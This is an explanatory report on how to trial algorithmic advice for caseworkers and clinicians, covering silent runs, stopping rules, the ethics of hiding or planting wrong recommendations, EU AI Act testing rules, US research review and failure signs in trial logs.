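In the silent run, the algorithm processes each new claim and stores a recommendation that nobody sees. If an audit of 500 of these claims finds the algorithm right on 90%, its true accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%. The software should also assign every claim to an arm, although neither arm shows advice yet. A clear gap between the two arms' error rates at this stage points to a fault in the assignment or the records.

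Any test that uses false labels, shuffled scores or planted errors belongs in the second stage, on closed claims. Staff can also use that stage to say what they find confusing.

In the third stage, two of the 40 caseworkers see recommendations on all their claims, and a colleague checks each decision before it takes effect. This stage is meant to find faults, such as a recommendation attached to the wrong file. A fault that affects 1% of claims has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in the stage's 400 claims, but one that affects 0.1% has only a 33% chance. The 400 claims will include only about 40 wrong recommendations, too few to measure over-reliance.

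### When to stop

Before the full trial starts, the office should decide when it will look at the results and what results would make it stop. It could pause after 1,000 audited claims per arm if the error rate is at least 3 points higher with advice than without. This rule would pause the trial about 86% of the time if the advice really raised errors from 20% to 25%, and about 5% of the time if the advice made no difference.

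Stopping early because the advice seems to help requires stronger evidence. An office that tests at the 5% level five times, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. A common remedy is to stop early for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001. Even then, the estimated benefit will tend to be too high, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the advice look better than it is. The estimate will also cover only the first weeks of use.

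Either rule works only if audit results arrive while the trial is still running. If audits take three months and the trial lasts two, the office needs faster warning signs, such as appeals, complaints and the refusal rate in each arm.

### A hospital programme of rapid tests

*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza et al., 2021) describes a programme of randomised A/B tests of alerts in the electronic patient record at NYU Langone Health, a hospital network in New York. The number of alerts had grown from 13 to 117 in five years, and staff ignored many of them.

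One alert prompted nurses to order a flu vaccine for eligible patients. It appeared about 23 times per patient per day, and nurses accepted it only 2% of the time. Interviews suggested that nurses thought they needed a doctor's signature, so the team wrote a new version saying no signature was needed. In a five-week trial with about 4,000 patients, the old alert appeared 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times (p = 0.52).

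The disappointing result led the team to look more closely at how the alert worked. Nurses who dismissed it did not realise it would return the next time they entered data. The team removed the dismiss button, and later switched the alert off in unsuitable units and let nurses postpone it. The alert then appeared 7.3 times per patient per day.

Austrian and colleagues did not randomise these later changes, because they no longer thought the old and new versions might be equally good. The drop in alerts is large enough to leave little doubt that the changes caused it, but their effect on vaccination is less clear. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* reports that the changes did not lower the rate of vaccine orders, but compliance with vaccination at discharge was 90.8% during the trial and 87.7% and 89.0% in the two later periods. Randomisation would have shown whether the alert caused this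 difference, which may instead be due to the periods covering different months.

The second alert reminded doctors to counsel smokers. Over eight months, the team randomised outpatient practices to messages about extra income, quality of care or the institution's policy, and later added pictures. No version did significantly better. In the first round, the odds of acceptance with the income message were 0.89 times those with the policy message (95% interval 0.48 to 1.67). Although the alert had appeared about 27,000 times, the practices differed so much that a large effect in either direction was still possible.

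Several practical problems made the result harder to interpret:

- Before the trial, doctors in one group of practices already accepted the alert 26% of the time, compared with 21% in the other two. The team had not checked.
- The network merged and removed practices during the trials.
- The record system stored data by department, while the team analysed them by practice.
- No group kept the original alert.

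A silent run would probably have exposed the first and third of these. The team now checks baseline rates before it randomises, and recommends randomising at the level where the system reports data. It also recommends starting with a small, uncontroversial change, so staff can concentrate on getting the testing system to work.

### Which designs are defensible on live cases

| Design | On live cases | Reason |
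|---|---|---|
| Hiding the recommendation | Usually defensible | Nobody yet knows whether showing it helps |
| Naming the true source or leaving it out | Usually defensible | Everything on the screen is true |
| Naming a false source | Not defensible | It deceives staff and leaves a false record |
| Choosing between two equally good scores | Defensible | The office would be willing to use either for everyone |
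| Shuffling or shifting the score | Not defensible | The office knows the displayed number is worse |
| Planting a wrong recommendation | Very hard to justify | It predictably causes wrong decisions |

Hiding the advice is acceptable only while there is real doubt about whether it helps, a condition called equipoise. A hospital should not hide a reliable warning about a drug allergy. In the benefits office, the advice turned out to reduce the error rate by 4.4 percentage points, so hiding it on 4,000 claims led to about 176 extra errors. The trial was not unethical, because nobody knew the result beforehand, but that result would be a strong argument against repeating the trial.

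#### The expected harm of planted errors

Suppose the office wants to show caseworkers wrong recommendations on 200 live claims. It does not yet know the right decisions, so it can only reverse the algorithm's recommendations. Since the algorithm is right 90% of the time, about 180 of the reversed recommendations will be wrong and 20 right. In the earlier test on closed claims, caseworkers erred on 10% of claims after right advice, 20% without advice and 38% after wrong advice. At those rates, the office can expect the following results.

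| What caseworkers see on the 200 claims | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's own recommendation | 26 |
| No recommendation | 40 |
| The reversed recommendation | 70 |

Reversing the advice therefore causes about 30 more wrong decisions than hiding it. If 24 of these are wrongful refusals, and each claimant loses £90 a week for ten weeks before winning an appeal, claimants lose £21,600 in total, and more if some never appeal.

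The office could correct the planted errors before any decision takes effect. Its software would hold each of the 200 decisions and send the claim to a second caseworker, who decides it without a recommendation. The expected number of wrong decisions then falls back to 40. If the hold fails on some claims,

extra wrong decisions = claims with reversed advice × added chance of error × share of holds that fail.

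With a 5% failure rate, this is 200 × 0.15 × 0.05, or 1.5 claims. The office also has to pay for 200 second decisions, and the claimants wait longer.

A hold cannot undo everything, because a caseworker may already have told the claimant on the phone that the claim will fail, and a defendant hears a bail decision in court as the judge makes it. Closed claims mixed into the normal queue provide much the same evidence, so there is little reason to plant errors on live claims, even with good safeguards.

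### What to tell staff

Caseworkers may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks them to join a trial that measures their behaviour. An ethics committee or staff representatives can check beforehand that the trial is reasonable. The office should also promise not to use individual results in performance reviews. Otherwise, caseworkers might copy the algorithm's recommendation because a mistake is easier to defend if the algorithm made it too.

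Staff will usually notice that recommendations appear on only some claims. Grimon and Mills report that social workers in the child protection trial knew about the experiment and that the score would be unavailable for some families at random. Managers encouraged them to consult the score, and training examples warned them against deciding on it alone. The trial therefore measured the effect of the score combined with that training. An agency that installs the software without the training may get a different result.

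Telling staff that someone is studying their decisions can make them more careful. If this happens equally in both arms, the comparison remains fair, but it describes unusually careful staff. Over-reliance in particular may look rarer than it normally is. The office can check for this by comparing the hidden arm with the silent run. If caseworkers made errors on 20% of claims before the announcement and 17% afterwards, still without advice, the announcement may have changed their work. Announcing the trial a month or two before it starts gives this effect time to fade.

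Staff need to know that the office is testing the advice and recording their decisions, but not which result the researchers expect. If the queue contains closed test claims, the office can say so without identifying them.

### What to tell the people decided about

Claimants did not choose to take part, and they bear most of the consequences. The office can tell them in a general notice that it is testing an algorithm, that a person makes every decision and that they can appeal. It need not tell each claimant whether the caseworker saw the algorithm's advice. Someone who learns that the caseworker had no advice might be more likely to appeal, which would make appeals a biased measure of errors.

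If the trial requires individual consent, the office should ask for it before assigning claims to arms. If it asked only claimants whose claims were about to be decided with the algorithm's advice, that arm would include only people who consented, while the other would also include people who would have refused. If 60% of claimants consent, the trial has 4,800 claims instead of 8,000, and its results may not apply to those who refused.

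Even notifying people is sometimes difficult. In the child protection trial, the agency left about 70% of reports uninvestigated, and Grimon and Mills note that these families often never learned they had been reported. Asking them for consent would have revealed the report. A strict rule of individual consent would probably have prevented the trial, even though the trial's results suggest that access to the score protected children.

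### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's eligibility for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight of these systems. Providers, the organisations that develop or market a system, must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it. A live test of a high-risk system therefore can't include an arm in which caseworkers have to follow the recommendation. The article does not require anyone to measure how often people over-rely on the system.

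In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparations by member states had made compliance harder than expected. The main dates are now these:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Articles 60 and 61, on real-world testing and informed consent | 2 August 2026 |
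| Article 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page gives the first date, which is the Act's general starting date. The Digital Policy Alert's entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* confirms that the amended testing rules became applicable that day. The last three dates come from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

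#### Real-world testing under Articles 60 and 61

Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system on real cases before putting it on the market or into service, alone or with the organisation that will use it. It originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus added some products in Annex I, including medical devices, so Article 60 can now apply to a hospital's diagnostic software. A new Article 60a lets member states set up similar schemes for other products, such as cars and aircraft.

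The European Commission's *Recital 141* page summarises the conditions. The provider must

- submit a testing plan to the national supervisory authority and register the test;
- obtain informed consent, except in law enforcement where asking would make the test impossible;
- give vulnerable people extra protection;
- make sure that people can disregard and reverse the system's output.

Article 60 limits a test to six months, which the provider can extend by another six. That may be too short to observe long-term habits or loss of skill. Any ethics review required by other laws still applies, and consent to the test does not count as consent to the processing of personal data.

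The Act is less clear about who has to consent. It defines a subject as a person who "participates in testing in real-world conditions" (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a* page), which could mean the caseworker, the claimant or both. The rules on reversing outputs and protecting vulnerable people make most sense if claimants count as subjects, so an office should plan to ask for their consent unless the authority tells it otherwise, and it is safer to ask caseworkers too.

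Article 60 probably doesn't apply when a benefits office hides the recommendations of a tool already in service, because it covers testing before a tool enters service. Data-protection law and national rules on fair administration still apply. From December 2027, Article 26 will also require organisations to tell people when an Annex III system is used to help make decisions about them.

EDRi, a European digital-rights network, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on real-world testing.

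### Research or service improvement in the United States

American rules depend more on whether a test counts as research. The Common Rule covers research on people that is conducted or funded by federal agencies, and defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Such research normally needs approval from an ethics committee called an institutional review board. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without a waiver. Separate provisions relax the requirements for some studies of public benefit programmes. A pilot that a county pays for itself may fall outside the Common Rule, though state law may still apply.

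A hospital or office that tests two displays only to improve its own service may not be doing research in this sense. At NYU Langone, the team worked with the review board in advance so that it could usually certify its own alert tests as quality improvement without a separate review each time, which let it launch new versions quickly. The team also registered the two trials publicly and published the results, so a test's method and publication alone do not show whether it counts as research.

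Self-certification seems reasonable for a change in an alert's wording, when every version is acceptable care. It is a poor safeguard for riskier tests, because the people who want to run the test also decide whether anyone else reviews it. An office could allow self-certification only when it would be willing to give any of the versions to everyone. Tests with planted errors would then always go to an independent reviewer, even if the office never meant to publish the results.

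### Practical failures and their signs in the logs

| Failure | Sign in the logs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can predict or influence the arm | Arms of unequal size, or with different kinds of claim | Let software assign the arm after registration |
| Staff share recommendations | Agreement rises on claims where the recommendation is hidden | Randomise teams or offices |
| Advice arrives by another route | Hidden scores appear in notes or on other screens | Close the route, and keep the claims in their assigned arm |
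| The model changes | A new version number, or a jump in recommended refusals | Fix the version in advance, or analyse the periods separately |
| Novelty wears off | Reading time and the effect shrink over the weeks | Run the trial for longer |
| Few people use the advice | Recommendations remain unopened | Improve the display before a new trial |

If a claim's arm depends on whether its case number is odd or even, as in Dane County, people can easily predict the arm and could steer claims into it. Suppose the office expects about 4,000 claims per arm but finds 4,150 in one and 3,850 in the other. With fair random assignment, a gap at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand trials. Swapping strong claims for weak ones would keep the counts equal, but it could show up in the stored recommendations, because the algorithm should recommend refusal about equally often in both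 arms.

It is harder to tell whether caseworkers are sharing recommendations. If agreement with the algorithm on hidden claims rises from 74% in the silent run to 78% in the sixth week, sharing may be the cause, but caseworkers may have learned the algorithm's patterns, or the claims may have become easier. A team that never sees recommendations helps to separate these explanations, because easier claims would raise its agreement too.

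An office that rents a language model from an outside company may not know when the model changes. It can check by submitting the same 50 test questions every week and comparing the answers. If the company must replace the model during the trial, the office should keep the old one running in the background for as long as possible to see which recommendations changed.

#### What went wrong in the child protection trial

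The child protection trial ran for 17 months in a large Colorado county, and its researchers documented several of these problems.

For a small number of children, a programming mistake made the chance of being in each arm depend on how many siblings they had. Grimon and Mills corrected for this by comparing children from sibling groups of the same size. They could do this because they knew exactly how the mistake had affected the assignment, which is a good reason to keep every version of the assignment code.

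Many families are reported to the agency more than once. If each report had been randomised separately, a family reported twice would have had a 75% chance that its score was shown at least once, and the control group would gradually have disappeared. Grimon and Mills instead kept each household in the arm it was first assigned to, and tracked households through the mother because families often change. Even so, teams could see the score for 80 children in the control group after their families changed.

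For 11% of the children whose scores should have been available, teams tried to look up the score but the tool was temporarily down. These children later did about as well as those in the control group. That fits the idea that the score itself made the difference, although nobody assigned the outages at random. An office should record each outage separately so it does not mistake a technical fault for staff ignoring the tool.

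The researchers also checked whether showing more scores on a given day harmed the other families the teams discussed that day. They found no sign of harm, but the confidence intervals were wide.

Finally, the benefit was similar for children first reported in each of the first three quarters of the trial and absent for those first reported in the last. This may simply reflect short follow-up. The researchers had little time to observe hospital visits by the last group, and children reported again after the trial had their scores shown whichever arm they had been in. A novelty effect wearing off could also produce this pattern. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst should follow every case for the same length of time.

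### Reporting the trial

Two checklists from medicine cover most of what a reader needs to know about such a trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents one of them, CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. The new items include the algorithm's version, how the trial handled poor or missing input data, the expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of the algorithm's errors.

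DECIDE-AI covers the earlier stage, when a clinic first uses a system on a small scale. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems driven by artificial intelligence*. Researchers following it report how often people used the system, how often and why they departed from its recommendations, whether their use changed as they learned, and whether anyone modified the system during the study. The benefits office could use it for the 400 claims in its third stage and CONSORT-AI for the full trial. Following either checklist won't make a badly designed trial reliable, but readers can't judge over-reliance if a report omits the algorithm's errors.

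Reports should also separate what the researchers planned from what they chose later. The 21% fall in injury admissions in the child protection trial was one of six outcomes registered in advance, but it was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The researchers prefer an index that combines all six outcomes, which improved significantly (p = 0.046). They disclose that they did not specify the index in advance, and they report several alternatives. The trial is encouraging evidence that the tool protected children, but the 21% figure alone makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

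### Evidence before relying on human oversight

Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will review its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies rely on. The promise of oversight can then make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift blame for its errors to front-line staff.

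Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the justification. This goes further than Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to notice and override a system's errors but does not require anyone to show that they do.

A small agency that decides a few hundred claims a year would need decades to collect the roughly 290 wrong recommendations per arm that the benefits office's test requires. It could instead pool trials with agencies that use the same software, or test its staff on closed claims with planted errors. Tests with planted errors reproduce daily work imperfectly, but they are much better evidence than a policy that staff will check the output.

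Another objection is that the requirement could delay tools that help people. In the benefits office, advice reduced errors overall, so each month of delay would leave some claimants with wrong decisions that the tool would have prevented. But where the algorithm was wrong, caseworkers made more errors with its advice than without it. Under Green's proposal, the office could still defend the tool by citing the overall improvement, but it could not claim that caseworkers protect claimants from the algorithm's mistakes as well as they would without its advice.
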